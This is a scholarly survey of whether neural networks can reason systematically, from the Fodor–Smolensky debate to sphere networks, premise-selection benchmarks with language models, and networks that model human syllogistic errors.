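In their 1990 reply to Smolensky, Fodor and McLaughlin objected that the parts of a tensor product, unlike those of a classical symbol, have no causal role of their own. In the tensor code for "all bakers are artists", the units hold 4, −2, 3 and 1. The vector for "bakers" was used to compute these numbers, but no unit holds it. Fodor and McLaughlin thought it would be a miracle if the network's behaviour depended on a vector that wasn't there.

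A related worry is that the four numbers don't determine which parts were combined to make them. They are also the sum of (4, 3) bound to a role (1, 0) and (−2, 1) bound to a role (0, 1). In *Are feedforward and recurrent networks systematic?*, Phillips says that there is generally no unique way to break a vector into the parts it supposedly represents, and gives this as half of the case against networks.

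Smolensky had never wanted the parts to work as they do in a classical machine. In the 1990 paper he wrote that a network merely running a symbol system might be faster and more fault-tolerant but would be just as brittle. He treated operations such as taking the first item of a list as mathematical relations between patterns of activity, not as steps a network carries out in sequence. In later replies to Fodor he accepted that the parts don't drive the processing, but argued that they still explain it, because describing the network in terms of words and roles shows why it computes the function it does.

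The weights in the Barbara example support him up to a point. They add and subtract units in pairs, so they respond to the code as a binding to the roles (1, 1) and (1, −1) and not as any other sum. If we change "artists" to "dentists" in the first premise, the conclusion changes to match, and the inference needs no more sensitivity to parts than that. But someone chose those weights, whereas Fodor and McLaughlin wanted an architecture that guarantees systematicity.

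### Binding by timing

Lokendra Shastri and Venkat Ajjanagadde's SHRUTI (1993) binds words to roles by timing. Its units fire in a regular rhythm, and a word and a role belong together if their units fire at the same moment in the cycle. The idea came from neuroscience, where researchers had proposed that brain cells responding to the same object fire at the same time.

Suppose SHRUTI receives the fact that John gave Mary a book. The units for John and "giver" fire together, followed slightly later by those for Mary and "recipient", and then by those for the book and "thing given". A connection from "recipient" to "owner" makes "owner" fire in step with "recipient" and therefore with Mary. Another connection, from "owner" to "possible seller", makes that unit fire in step too. After two steps the network has inferred, without copying "Mary" anywhere, that Mary owns the book and can sell it.

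One cycle fits only a limited number of separate moments, so the model predicts a limit on how many things a person can keep apart while reasoning, which Shastri and Ajjanagadde put at about ten. They also predicted that a person can use the same predicate only about three times at once, because each use needs its own copy of the role units.

In *A Connectionist Model of Reflective Reasoning Using Temporal Properties of Node Firing*, Sougné (1996) considers neurons that fire every 12 to 33 milliseconds and counts two as synchronous if they fire within the same window of about 3 to 6 milliseconds. He calculates that about ten windows fit in a cycle, close to the traditional estimate of seven plus or minus two items in working memory. Ten is near the top of the range, because the slowest cycle has room for eleven windows of 3 milliseconds but only five of 6 milliseconds.

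The limit on predicates is more awkward for syllogisms. Barbara uses "all ... are ..." twice in its premises and again in its conclusion. With only one set of role units, "bakers" and "chemists" would both fire with the subject role, while "artists" and "bakers" would both fire with the predicate role. The network couldn't distinguish the premises it was given from "all bakers are bakers" and "all chemists are artists". The last statement happens to be the right conclusion, but the network would reach it in the same way from premises that didn't support it.

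SHRUTI was a model of quick, effortless inference, whereas people take about five seconds over a single deductive step. Sougné, who later named his own model INFERNET, extended the idea to slower reasoning. His network can add windows of synchrony during an inference and adjust its connections to encode a rule it has just received. He predicted that people would find a conditional harder if it contained more things to keep apart, and tested this on thirty participants. One group reasoned from the rule that if Tom gives Gus a candy, he has given one to Lawrence, which needs six windows. The other group's rule was that if Tom gives Gus a candy, he has stolen money from Mary, which needs eight. Eight windows of 6 milliseconds each would require a 48-millisecond cycle, slower than the rhythms he considers realistic.

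The group with six windows gave logically consistent sets of answers more often and took an average of 4.9 seconds per answer, against 6.5 for the other group. The result fits the model, but it also fits any theory in which holding more things in mind takes effort. The rule with eight windows is also a stranger instruction. The model cannot use one predicate twice at the same time, which Sougné lists as a limitation.

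Bechtel and Abrahamsen doubt that brains could contain such precise wiring, and note that no existing learning rule could have produced it. The wiring also matters to the argument about systematicity. SHRUTI treats John and Mary alike because any name can fire in step with any role, an advance on using one node per statement. But its rules exist only because its builders connected "recipient" to "owner", and they could have left that connection out.

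### Learning the codes

In 1990, Chalmers trained a network to form its own codes for sentences. He used a design by the computer scientist Jordan Pollack, the recursive auto-associative memory or RAAM. Pollack's version has three groups of 16 input units, a hidden layer of 16 units, and three groups of 16 output units. The network learns to reproduce its input as its output. The words "loved", "John" and "Mary" go in on 48 units and have to pass through 16, so the hidden layer comes to hold a compressed code for all three. This code is the same size as the code for a word, so it can serve as one of the three inputs when the network encodes "Pat knew John loved Mary". The second half of the network unpacks the codes.

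Pollack showed that another network could work on the compressed codes directly. He trained it to turn the code for "x loved y" into the code for "y loved x", using 12 of the 16 possible pairs of names, and it got the other four right. Formally, this is like the step from "no artists are bakers" to "no bakers are artists". Bechtel and Abrahamsen consider Pollack's test easy, because 16 units that can take any value between 0 and 1 can easily store 48 zeros and ones.

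Chalmers set a harder task, turning active sentences into passive ones. Five names and five verbs make 125 active sentences, such as "John love Michael". He trained a RAAM to compress 40 of them and their passive counterparts, then trained a second network to turn each compressed active sentence into its compressed passive in a single pass. When he tested it on 40 new sentences, 65% of the results unpacked into the correct passive. In all but one of the errors, a word was replaced by another of the same type, such as one name by another.

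The weakness was apparently in the encoding, because the second network made no errors on sentences outside its own training set when the RAAM had trained on all the sentences. *Distributed representations for extended syntactic transformation* attributes the weakness to the vectors Chalmers chose for his words, and reports 100% generalisation with different vectors.

Chalmers thought the experiment took connectionism beyond implementing classical machines. A classical machine has to take a sentence apart to rearrange it. His second network converted one code directly into the other without recovering the words, so it was sensitive to sentence structure even though its codes did not literally contain the words. This is a reasonable answer to Fodor and McLaughlin's charge that such sensitivity would be a miracle. Whether the network was systematic depends on what it was trained on.

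### How new were the new sentences?

Hadley defined grades of systematicity to settle such questions. A network is weakly systematic if it can handle new sentences, but only when every word appeared in the same position in training. It is quasi-systematic if it can also handle sentences inside other sentences, under the same restriction. It is strongly systematic if it can also handle words in positions where they did not appear in training.

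By this standard, Chalmers' network showed only weak systematicity. The chance that a given name never appeared as a subject in a random 40 of the 125 sentences is less than one in 10,000. Hadley concluded that several other well-known models, including Smolensky's, had not demonstrated strong systematicity either.

Phillips explains why an ordinary network with one unit for each word in each position can't generalize to a word in a new position. If "Mary" appears only as a subject during training, the output unit for "Mary as object" should always be off, so no example shows the network when to turn it on. The input unit for "Mary as object" is also always off, and the delta rule never changes the weights from such a unit.

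A recurrent network, which reads words one after another through the same units, does better. Phillips trained one to repeat pairs of items drawn from a set of five, and one of the five never came second in training. After 200 training pairs, the network repeated that item perfectly in second place. After 50, it was right 76% of the time on average, counting the most active unit as its answer. But the network didn't generalise across positions when the task was to answer a question about one member of the pair.

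Lars Niklasson and Tim van Gelder reported a more ambitious success in *On being systematically connectionist* (1994). Their networks transformed logical formulas, for example by rewriting "if p then q" as "not p or q", and handled symbols absent from the training set. Phillips objects to how the symbols were coded. In Niklasson's 1993 version, the codes for p, q, r and s all shared one feature. Training used p, q and r, and the test used s, whose code contained only the shared feature, so the network had already trained on every part of the "new" symbol. The 1994 codes also included each symbol's category.

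This objection is strong against the claim that the networks discovered what kind of thing s was, but weaker against similar codes in general. Suppose a network with no hidden layer learns the Barbara copying task from tensor product codes, and "chemists" appears in training as the middle term and as the subject of the conclusion, but never as its predicate. If the training set is varied enough, any weights that fit all the examples will also copy "chemists" correctly as a predicate. This is because the two-unit code for "chemists" is a weighted sum of the codes for "bakers" and "artists", so the network's outputs for those words determine its output for "chemists". If each word had its own unit instead, the training examples would not determine how the network copies "chemists" as a predicate.

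Overlapping codes can produce strong systematicity, and Phillips accepts this as one of two ways forward for connectionists. The other is to find networks that don't need overlap. He says that those who rely on overlap have to explain where it comes from. They also can't rely on the look or sound of a word, since "dogs" is a verb in "John dogs Mary" and a noun in "John loves dogs".

### Proofs on paper

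In *Natural Deduction in Connectionist Systems* (1994), Bechtel suggested that the structure is in the sentences people read, write and say to themselves, and that the mind only has to recognise patterns in them. He therefore did without structured codes inside the network. To multiply 343 by 822, most people write the numbers down and do a series of small multiplications that they know by heart, using the layout on the page to keep track of the rest. Bechtel thought logic worked in a similar way. His students had trouble seeing whether an argument was an instance of modus ponens, and improved with practice rather than by being told the rule.

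His network constructed proofs one line at a time. One problem was to derive "D and B" from "A and B", "if A then not C", and "C or D". The lines of the proof are "A", "not C", "D", "B", and "D and B". The network had eight groups of 13 input units for the desired conclusion, the premises and the lines so far, 20 hidden units, and 13 output units for the next line.

Bechtel used 14 proof patterns, each with its premises in three different orders and with the letters A to D assigned in all 24 possible ways, making 1,008 proofs. The network trained on the 756 proofs that used 18 of the assignments, and learned them all. Bechtel then tested it on the other 252 proofs, which contained 936 steps. A step counted as correct if every output unit that should have been on was above 0.5 and all the others were below 0.5. The network got 767 steps right, or 81.9%. All its errors were in the letters,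 never in "not" or the connectives. If the most active letter unit had counted as the answer, the score would have been 90.5%.

Those scores measure individual steps rather than whole proofs. After each step, Bechtel gave the network the correct line, whatever it had produced, so a mistake never affected later lines. If the errors had been randomly distributed, only about half of the proofs would have been entirely correct.

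The errors were clustered. Four of the patterns begin by deriving the same letter, and when that letter was D, the network got that line wrong in 14 of 24 proofs. It made no such mistake in the eight proofs where the second premise came first. Bechtel takes such clusters as evidence that the network had learned general patterns, some of them wrong. But they look more like the gaps Fodor and Pylyshyn predicted, since a person who can derive D from "A or D" and "not A" can usually do so whichever premise comes first.

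The network scored 78.6% (198 of 252 steps) on six new proof patterns that combined familiar steps in unfamiliar ways, which is evidence that it had not memorised whole proofs. The shuffled premises are also evidence of this. Bechtel began shuffling them after the logician John Nolt showed that an early version of the task could be solved by looking at the positions of the statements. But the network, which was weakly systematic in Hadley's terms, only ever dealt with four letters, and Bechtel doubted that it could have used a fifth.

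Even if a better network could use external symbols, they would explain only why a page can hold "B and A" as easily as "A and B", not why a reader who can draw a conclusion from one can also draw it from the other, which is what Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted explained. Bechtel also counts silent inner speech as external. That brings him nearer to Fodor than the word "external" suggests, because a sentence that someone rehearses silently and then acts on has parts that affect what happens next.

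### Rules among the hidden units

Bechtel did not try to work out what his network's hidden units were doing, but István Berkeley and four colleagues did this in 1995 for a network trained on simpler logic problems. The problem set, which Bechtel and Abrahamsen had devised in 1991, contained 576 arguments, half of them valid, built from forms such as modus ponens, modus tollens and "A or B; not A; so B". The task was to identify each argument's form and whether it was valid. Bechtel and Abrahamsen's own network trained on 192 arguments and then got 139 of another 192 right (72%), where guessing would have given 12.5%. After training on both sets, it got 84% of the last 192 right.

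Berkeley's group used hidden units that respond most strongly to one level of input and less to anything above or below it. Berkeley recounts in *What the #$*%! is a Subsymbol?* that the group trained the network on all 576 arguments, recorded each hidden unit's activation for every argument, and plotted the values. For most units, the values fell into a few narrow bands. The group then looked for what the arguments in each band had in common.

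One hidden unit distinguished the connectives. Its activation was around 0.03 for every argument with "or", 0.11 for "if ... then", and 0.82 for "not both". Other units were less clear-cut, and some activation bands had no interpretation. But for all valid cases of modus ponens, the ten hidden units fell into the same combination of bands, and the features associated with those bands were almost exactly the conditions in the textbook rule. Berkeley concluded that there was at least a preliminary case for regarding such networks as symbolic systems.

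Bechtel and Abrahamsen disagree. They accept that some of the network's knowledge can fairly be described as rules, but they think the network approximates rules without containing them, because each hidden unit responds to several features and each feature affects several units. They suggest that the bands nobody could interpret may have helped the network in ways that a few simple rules would not capture. They also point out that the units' bell-shaped response produced the bands, so ordinary networks may not have them.

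The network's version of modus ponens differed from the textbook's only in that it did not check whether the conclusion had a "not" that the second half of the conditional lacked. Its rule would therefore accept "If A then B; A; therefore not B" as valid. None of the 576 arguments had that form. The invalid conditionals all had the form "If A then B; B; therefore A" or "If A then B; not A; therefore not B", so the omission caused no errors in training. Because the group trained the network on every problem in the set, they also had no new arguments left to test the rule on.

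## How have neural networks been made to solve syllogisms?

A high score on syllogisms proves little by itself. Only 256 forms exist, and 232 of them are invalid on the traditional reading. A program that always answered "invalid" would therefore score 91%, and a lookup table with one entry per form would score 100%.

A simple program can also work out the answers. Each person in a room may or may not be an artist, a baker or a chemist, which makes eight possible kinds of person. A categorical sentence means only that certain kinds are present or absent. "All chemists are bakers" excludes two kinds (chemists who aren't bakers, whether or not they are artists), and "all bakers are artists" excludes two more. The only chemists left are artists, so Barbara is valid.

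Two rooms that contain the same kinds of people make the same categorical sentences true, however many people they hold. Each person may or may not be an artist, a baker and a chemist, which gives eight kinds of people and 256 possible combinations of kinds. Of these, 218 include at least one artist, one baker and one chemist. Checking these 218 rooms is enough to establish that a syllogism is valid, although checking models can't usually establish validity. A network could check each room with a few threshold units that turn on if the premises are true there and the conclusion is false. If none turns on, the syllogism is valid.

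More telling tests use unfamiliar terms or more than two premises, or compare a network's mistakes with people's.

### Imaginary people in a grid

The psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird proposed that people reason by imagining a few individuals who fit the premises. Given "no artists are bakers" and "all bakers are chemists", someone might imagine two artists and, apart from them, two bakers who are also chemists. People who stop there give the common wrong answer, that no artists are chemists. A careful reasoner looks for other arrangements that fit the premises, such as one where one artist is also a chemist and one where both are. Only "some chemists are not artists" is true in all three, because the bakers are always chemists and never artists.

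A network that works this way has to create, copy, merge and discard imaginary people within seconds, and learning rules usually change weights too slowly for that. In *Simulation of an Array-Based Neural Net Model*, Barnden proposed encoding structure mainly in the positions of activity patterns within an array of units, rather than directly in the connections between units. Barnden (1988) called this relative-position encoding in *The Right of Free Association*.

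His Conposit system uses the technique to run a slightly simplified version of Johnson-Laird's theory. Each cell of its grid holds a pattern of activity that serves as a symbol. Symbols belong together if their cells are neighbours or, when the cells are far apart, if part of one pattern resembles part of the other. To combine two premises, Conposit copies and merges patterns until the bakers in one premise are the same imaginary people as the bakers in the other. When several people are equally suitable for the next step, tiny differences in signal timing determine which one Conposit uses, so the order is random.

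Conposit can represent a new term with a new pattern and no new wiring, so it should do as well with "wugs" as with "bakers". But its rules work on symbols whose parts are present in the grid, and Fodor and Pylyshyn would call that an implementation of the classical view. Barnden described the system as an attempt to close the gap between connectionism and symbol processing. Barnden (1989), in *Neural-Net Implementation of Complex Symbol-Processing in a Mental Model Approach*, presented the syllogism version as a demonstration of his encoding techniques, not as a psychological theory. Any human-like errors it made would come from Johnson-Laird's theory rather than from the network.

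### Spheres that search for counterexamples

*Sphere Neural Networks for Rational Reasoning* (Dong, Jamnik and Liò, 2024) represents whole sets instead of individuals. Each term is a sphere, which the network stores as the coordinates of its centre and its radius. The four sentence forms become conditions on the distance d between two centres and on the radii r.

| Sentence | Spheres | Condition |
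|---|---|---|
| All A are B | A lies inside B | d + r(A) ≤ r(B) |
| No A are B | A and B are separate | d ≥ r(A) + r(B) |
| Some A are B | A and B are not separate | d < r(A) + r(B) |
| Some A are not B | A does not lie inside B | d + r(A) > r(B) |

To test a syllogism, the network searches for a counterexample, an arrangement of three spheres in which the premises hold and the conclusion fails. A loss function measures how far the current arrangement is from meeting these conditions, and the network moves and resizes the spheres in small steps that reduce the loss. If the loss reaches zero, the arrangement is a counterexample and the syllogism is invalid.

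Dong, Jamnik and Liò (2026), in *Non-Zero Radius*, give the valid syllogism "Some Greeks are rich; no philosophers are rich; so some Greeks are not philosophers." In a counterexample, the premises would be true and all Greeks would be philosophers. The network starts with three identical spheres in the same place. It holds the philosophers' sphere still, moves the rich sphere until it is separate, and puts the Greeks' sphere inside the philosophers'. The Greeks' sphere is now separate from the rich sphere, which makes the first premise false.

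No other arrangement would work either. Suppose the philosophers' sphere has radius 3 and the rich sphere has radius 2. They are separate, so their centres are at least 5 apart. If the Greeks' sphere has radius 1 and lies inside the philosophers' sphere, its centre is at most 2 from the philosophers' centre, and therefore at least 3 from the rich sphere's centre. The radii of the Greeks' and rich spheres add up to 3, so those two spheres are separate. The philosophers' radius cancels out, and the result is the same for any sizes.

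People often make the invalid inference that no artists are chemists because no artists are bakers and all bakers are chemists. A counterexample needs the bakers' sphere to be inside the chemists' and separate from the artists', while the artists' and chemists' spheres overlap. Suppose the network holds the bakers' sphere still. The chemists' sphere already contains it, since the two start out identical and identical spheres contain each other. The artists' sphere moves away until it is separate from the bakers', but then it is separate from the chemists' too, and the network is stuck.

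It then restarts with the artists' sphere fixed, moves the chemists' sphere until it overlaps the artists', and shrinks the bakers' sphere to fit inside the part of the chemists' sphere that lies outside the artists'. Along a line, the artists' sphere could be centred at 0 with radius 1, the chemists' at 1.5 with radius 1, and the bakers' at 2 with radius 0.5. This arrangement meets all the conditions, so the inference is invalid.

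A failed search proves validity only if the search could not have missed a counterexample. Dong and colleagues therefore prove that, for any three categorical statements that can be true together, the network finds a suitable arrangement within one epoch. An epoch here is one run of the whole procedure, including a restart if necessary, and contains many small steps. They prove the same for a version in hyperbolic space, a curved space in which distances grow rapidly towards the edge.

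Dong, Jamnik and Liò (2025), in *Neural Reasoning for Sure Through Constructing Explainable Models*, tested the hyperbolic version on all 256 forms in nine numbers of dimensions, from 2 to 3,000. It classified all 2,304 cases correctly, finding the same 24 valid forms each time. On a laptop, it took 17.7 seconds on average to confirm a valid form and 3.5 seconds to refute an invalid one.

The guarantee applies only once someone has translated the sentences into relations between spheres. Every sphere has a positive size, so the network always treats terms as non-empty and counts 24 valid forms rather than 15. The guarantee also covers only the mathematical procedure, while a computer's arithmetic is approximate. The hyperbolic version's starting spheres are chosen to avoid the edge of the space, where the calculations can break down.

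In the 2024 work, the sphere network also handled longer arguments, correctly identifying all 240 valid ones among 1,200 chains of 3 to 12 terms. But it can't succeed on every list of categorical sentences. In 1999 the mathematicians Stefan Felsner, Peter Fishburn and William Trotter proved that there are finite patterns of inclusion among sets that no spheres can reproduce, in any number of dimensions. If the only counterexamples to an argument had such a pattern, the network would fail to find one and classify an invalid argument as valid.

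*An AI Monkey Gets Grapes for Sure* (Dong, Liò and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to "not" and "or" by drawing circles on the surface of a sphere, where everything outside a circle is another circle. The title refers to an experiment in which a monkey knows that a grape is in one of two jars, finds that the first is empty, and lifts the second. The new network correctly classified 64 forms of argument, half of them valid, in ten different numbers of dimensions.

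Their translation of "or" works for one grape but is too strong in general, because it turns "all F are G or H" into "either all F are G, or all F are H". Suppose all the pets in a house are cats or dogs, and some pet is not a cat. The translated premises imply that all the pets are dogs, but the house may have both cats and dogs.

### Does a hand-chosen geometry count as a neural solution?

Dong and colleagues call their system a neural network because it represents terms as vectors with a radius and repeatedly updates them to reduce a loss. In their view, it needs no training data because a valid conclusion only makes explicit what the premises already contain.

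The system learns nothing about logic. Its designers specified how to translate the four sentence forms into relations between spheres, which relations can change into which, and the order in which to hold spheres still. A conventional program for solving geometric problems would have the same components. Learned word vectors can supply the directions of the spheres' centres. In one of the 2024 experiments, this affected only the speed, shortening the search in about 90% of cases.

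The system comes close to explaining systematicity. If one sphere is inside a second and the second is inside a third, then the first is inside the third, whatever the spheres stand for. A designer would have to make a special effort to build a network that accepted Barbara for some terms and rejected it for others. The system represents the sentence "all chemists are bakers" only as a relation between two spheres, so no pattern in the network stands for the sentence and has "chemists" as a part. The system therefore isn't classical in the way that Conposit is, although the program that controls the search is. The sphere system proves that a vector system can handle every case of a form, but it leaves open whether a network could learn such a geometry.

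### Learning the forms from examples

In *Solving Valid Syllogistic Problems using a Bidirectional Heteroassociative Memory* (2014), Hébert, Chartier and Tremblay trained a bidirectional associative memory, a network that stores pairs of patterns and recalls one member of a pair when given the other. A follow-up study, *Learning valid categorical syllogisms using an associative memory* (2015), showed that the standard version of this network can't learn all the valid syllogisms because they are not linearly separable, meaning that no single layer of weights can separate the right answers from the wrong ones.

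Figure 2 shows why for a network in which separate input units encode the form of each premise. The example task is to decide whether "no artists are chemists" follows from the premises.

| | All artists are bakers | No artists are bakers |
|---|---|---|
| **All chemists are bakers** | Doesn't follow | Follows |
| **No chemists are bakers** | Follows | Doesn't follow |

The conclusion follows if exactly one of the premises begins with "no", and a single layer of weights can't compute "exactly one of the two". The 2015 study therefore added a network that does the job of a hidden layer, compressing the input without being told the right answers. The compressed version and the original input together are linearly separable, so the associative memory can learn from the combination. With the extra network, the system learned all the valid syllogisms. The associative memory alone could already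 handle the conditionally valid ones, which depend on some term not being empty.

This result shows that the network can store the valid forms, but not whether it can generalise, because it was trained on all of them, leaving none to test it on.

Wang, Jamnik and Liò introduced Euler Net in 2018. It takes in two pictures, each showing a pair of coloured circles that represent a premise, and outputs the possible relations between the two outer terms. After training on 80,000 examples, it scored 99.8% on 8,000 test examples. When Dong, Jamnik and Liò tested it on circles with random positions and sizes in *Data-driven Machine Learning Cannot Reach Symbolic-level Logical Reasoning* (2026), its score fell to 56%. They repeatedly collected its errors and retrained it on them, which raised the score to a peak of 97.8% after 19 rounds.

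They also tested the retrained network on 14,000 problems that they had made from sentences about real categories, half with a valid conclusion and half with its negation. It got 76% right, where guessing would give 50%, and made no errors on eight of the 24 valid forms. It fell short partly because a pair of circles can't express "some X are Y". The sentence allows the circles to overlap partly, X to lie inside Y, or Y to lie inside X, but a picture can show only one of these.

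Dong and colleagues argue that no amount of training data can give a network the reliability of symbolic logic. One of their reasons is that a language model divides a total probability of 1 between possible next words. After "all A are B, all B are C, therefore", both "all A are C" and "some A are C" are correct, but the model can't give both a probability of 1. This argument applies to networks that have to choose one answer, but not to a network with a separate output unit for each conclusion, which can turn on the units for both.

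Their other reason is that a network trained to recognise objects fills in missing parts. They trained Euler Net to reject pictures that contained only one circle, then showed it pictures in which one of the two circles was cut in half. It sometimes treated the half-circles as whole circles and drew a conclusion that the pictures did not support. They argue that training it on half-circles as well would only create new kinds of picture for it to misread. But Euler Net's mistake was in reading the premises rather than in drawing an inference from them. Its fragility is good evidence that a high test score doesn't prove a network has learned a rule, but much weaker evidence that no network can learn one through training.

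Retraining can also make a network worse at a task it had already learned. Dong, Liò and colleagues took a version of Euler Net that was perfect on ordinary syllogisms and retrained it to handle arguments with "or". It reached 100% on the new task, but its score on ordinary syllogisms dropped to 6.25%.

### Choosing premises from a long list

A two-premise syllogism comes with exactly the premises it needs, but people usually have to pick the relevant facts from everything they know. *Testing the limits of logical reasoning in neural and hybrid models* (Vargas Guzmán, Szymanik and Malicki, 2024) turns this selection into a task for networks. Given a knowledge base (a list of categorical sentences) and a hypothesis, the network has to mark the premises that prove the hypothesis, or mark nothing if it doesn't follow.

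One of their examples has six premises:

1. All a are b.
2. All b are c.
3. All b are d.
4. All e are f.
5. No d are f.
6. Some f are not e.

The hypothesis is that no a is an e. It follows because every a is a d, every e is an f, and no d is an f, so the network should mark premises 1, 3, 4 and 5.

The real knowledge bases had 78 premises about 66 terms, which allow 17,160 hypotheses, about 3,000 of them valid. Vargas Guzmán and colleagues trained four kinds of network on 75% of the valid hypotheses and 20% of the invalid ones, and tested them on the rest. The four were a plain network with a single large hidden layer, a recurrent network, a convolutional network (which applies the same small set of weights at every point along the input) and a transformer (the design behind today's language models). The table gives average scores in percent.

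| Network | All hypotheses | Valid hypotheses | Valid, with new combinations of premises | Valid, in a new knowledge base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 93.5 | 83.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Recurrent | 97.4 | 93.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Convolutional | 96.4 | 92.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Transformer | 96.1 | 93.6 | 0 | 0 |

About 94% of the test hypotheses were invalid, so a network that never marked a hypothesis as valid would have scored about 94% in the "all hypotheses" column. The scores on valid hypotheses are better evidence that the networks had learned something.

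To test new combinations, Vargas Guzmán and colleagues chose a chain of "all" premises and removed from training every proof that used two or more premises from that chain. The networks then failed on every such proof, even ones as simple as Barbara. They also did badly on types of inference absent from training. Vargas Guzmán and colleagues sort all syllogistic proofs into seven types, and on six of them no network scored above 2.5% without training on that type.

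Proof length also mattered. Networks trained only on proofs with up to a certain number of "all" premises did well on proofs with one more, but got worse as the proofs grew longer. Networks trained only on long proofs did much worse on short ones.

The zeros for new knowledge bases arose because each network was trained on only one knowledge base. The premises in its input were the same in every example, so nothing in training rewarded the network for using them. When the transformer was given a new knowledge base, its answers were correct for the old one 97% of the time. The convolutional network correctly rejected 95% of the invalid hypotheses in the new base, and Vargas Guzmán and colleagues conclude that it had learned to recognise when sentences are consistent. But a network that marked nothing when the premises were unfamiliar would also do well on invalid hypotheses and score zero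 on valid ones.

Vargas Guzmán, Szymanik and Malicki (2025), in *Hybrid Models for Natural Language Reasoning*, changed the training by using 30 knowledge bases, replacing the terms with various sets of nonsense words, and shuffling the premises. They also started from two small language models already trained on large amounts of text, Google's FLAN-T5 and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. Both models then marked exactly the right premises for 94% of the valid hypotheses in new knowledge bases. The terms were nonsense words, so familiarity with the subject can't have helped.

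To test the effect of length, they trained versions of each model without the shortest or the longest chains of "all" premises and compared them with versions trained on every length.

| Chains in the test | Model | Trained on every length | Trained without these lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | FLAN-T5 | 99% | 84% |
| Short | GPT-4o-mini | 98% | 76% |
| Long | FLAN-T5 | 79% | 80% |
| Long | GPT-4o-mini | 83% | 82% |

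Leaving short chains out of training lowered the models' scores, but leaving out long chains didn't, because the models found those hard even when they had trained on them. Fodor and Pylyshyn said no mind has this kind of gap, in which a reasoner can manage a longer inference but not the shorter one inside it. The worst case for GPT-4o-mini was the inference from "all a are b", "all c are d" and "some a are not d" to "some b are not c", with chains of premises in place of the "all" sentences. Its score on short versions fell from 91% to 20%.

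GPT-4o-mini sometimes marked all the premises it needed plus some it didn't. Vargas Guzmán and colleagues counted these answers as wrong, although a proof was still possible. Counting them as right raises its score on unfamiliar short chains by about 9 points, which recovers part of its loss. More seriously, both models sometimes made up premises that weren't in the knowledge base.

Vargas Guzmán and colleagues therefore propose a hybrid. A symbolic prover, an ordinary program that applies rules of inference, first searches for a proof using only the premises the network suggests. If it fails, it searches again with the full knowledge base. The network can also suggest which contradiction to look for in a proof by contradiction. However bad the suggestions are, the prover finds a proof whenever one exists and never accepts an invalid argument.

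The suggestions save time because with 30 terms there are 870 possible "all" sentences to consider at each step of a chain. But the hybrid's reliability comes entirely from the symbolic prover, so it gives connectionists no new explanation of systematic inference. It is closer to Fodor and Pylyshyn's 1988 suggestion that networks might handle some mental processes while symbols handle reasoning.

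### Networks that model people's answers

Other researchers have wanted networks to reproduce the conclusions people draw, including mistaken ones. In *Logics and Networks for Human Reasoning*, Hölldobler and Kencana Ramli built networks by hand for this purpose, using what they call the core method. They modelled arguments that use "if", not syllogisms.

Hölldobler and Kencana Ramli's networks use a logic in which a statement can be true, false or unknown. Each statement has one unit for true and one for false, and it is unknown if both are off. Each rule has two hidden units, which compute whether its conditions are met or violated. The network's output feeds back into its input until nothing changes. They prove that the network always reaches a stable state, and that this state contains exactly what the rules support.

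One of their examples comes from experiments by the psychologist Ruth Byrne. Participants read that if Marian has an essay to write, she will study late in the library, and that she has an essay to write. The network has the rule "she studies late if she has an essay and nothing abnormal prevents it", plus the facts that she has an essay and that nothing abnormal is happening. On the first pass, the units for these two facts turn on. On the second pass, the unit for "she studies late" turns on, and then nothing changes. In Byrne's experiment, 96% of people also concluded that she would study late.

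If Marian has no essay, the network concludes that she won't study late. This inference is invalid in classical logic, but 46% of people made it. When a further sentence says that she will also study late if she has textbooks to read, the network answers "unknown", and only 4% of people made the inference. When she has an essay but a further sentence says that she will study late if the library stays open, the network again answers "unknown", and only 38% of people concluded that she would study late.

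The network gives one answer where people are divided, so it can match the direction of these shifts but not the percentages. The modeller also decides how to translate each sentence into rules, and the network computes the consequences. Its answers differ because the modeller treats textbooks as another reason to study and a closed library as an obstacle. Hölldobler and Kencana Ramli expect that similar networks with smoother units could learn by backpropagation.

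Neural networks have a large record of human answers to syllogisms to learn from. In *A Machine Learning Approach for Syllogistic Reasoning*, Riesterer, Brand and Ragni trained an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress its input and then reconstruct it. Each participant had chosen one of nine responses (eight conclusions and "nothing follows") for each of the 64 premise pairs. The researchers coded each person's answers as 576 zeros and ones, which the autoencoder compressed to 42 numbers. When half of a person's answers were missing, it filled them in with 48% precision, compared with 11% for random guessing. It also did better than always choosing the most common answer, so people's mistakes show individual patterns.

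Anthony (2026), in *AI Mental Models*, trained networks to predict the percentage of people who give each of the nine responses, using data that Sangeet Khemlani and Johnson-Laird compiled in 2012. The input was a list of 29 numbers encoding the forms of the two premises and the positions of their terms. The simplest network had one hidden layer of 64 units.

Another network has two separate paths from the input to the nine responses. The path that Anthony calls "intuition" has only four hidden units. The "deliberation" path calculates five possible internal states of four units each and blends them using weights that depend on the premises. Anthony trained each network on about four-fifths of the premise pairs and tested it on the rest, five times in total, so that every pair was in the test set once. The table shows the correlation between predicted and actual percentages, where 1 would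 be a perfect match.

| Network | Adjustable numbers | Correlation on premise pairs outside the training set |
|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer | 2,505 | 0.71 |
| "Intuition" path | 165 | 0.73 |
| "Deliberation" path | 470 | 0.82 |

These networks generalise to new premise pairs, which a network with a separate hidden unit for each pair can't do. Khemlani and Johnson-Laird's computer model of mental models reaches about 0.80, but they fitted it to all 64 pairs, so Anthony's test was harder.

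The deliberation path did significantly better than the intuition path (p = 0.01). Its lead over the plain network was not statistically significant (p = 0.19), with only five rounds of testing. It also has almost three times as many adjustable numbers as the intuition path, so its advantage may come from its size and not from anything like deliberation. Anthony notes that the path doesn't build a model of the premises, look for counterexamples or revise an answer, which is what deliberation means in Johnson-Laird's theory.

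The improvement was largest for the response "nothing follows", where the correlation rose from 0.44 for the intuition path to 0.71. This response is important for a model to predict because many of people's errors on syllogisms are conclusions drawn where none follows. All the networks did badly on "all" conclusions that reverse the usual order of the terms, with correlations of at most 0.22. Anthony suggests that this is because people rarely give such conclusions.

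In a separate run on one split of the data, Anthony also examined what the five internal states did. One state mostly produced "some are not" conclusions, and another was active for many kinds of premises. Removing the state that the trained network used most cut its correlation on the test pairs from 0.85 to 0.26, while removing one it hardly used made no difference. When Anthony repeated the training with different starting weights and splits, the network relied mainly on two to four states each time, though not the same ones.

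The network cannot model the content effect because its 29 input numbers describe only the forms of the premises. It makes the same predictions for an argument about roses as for one about cats.

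## How can a network of networks compute necessity and possibility?

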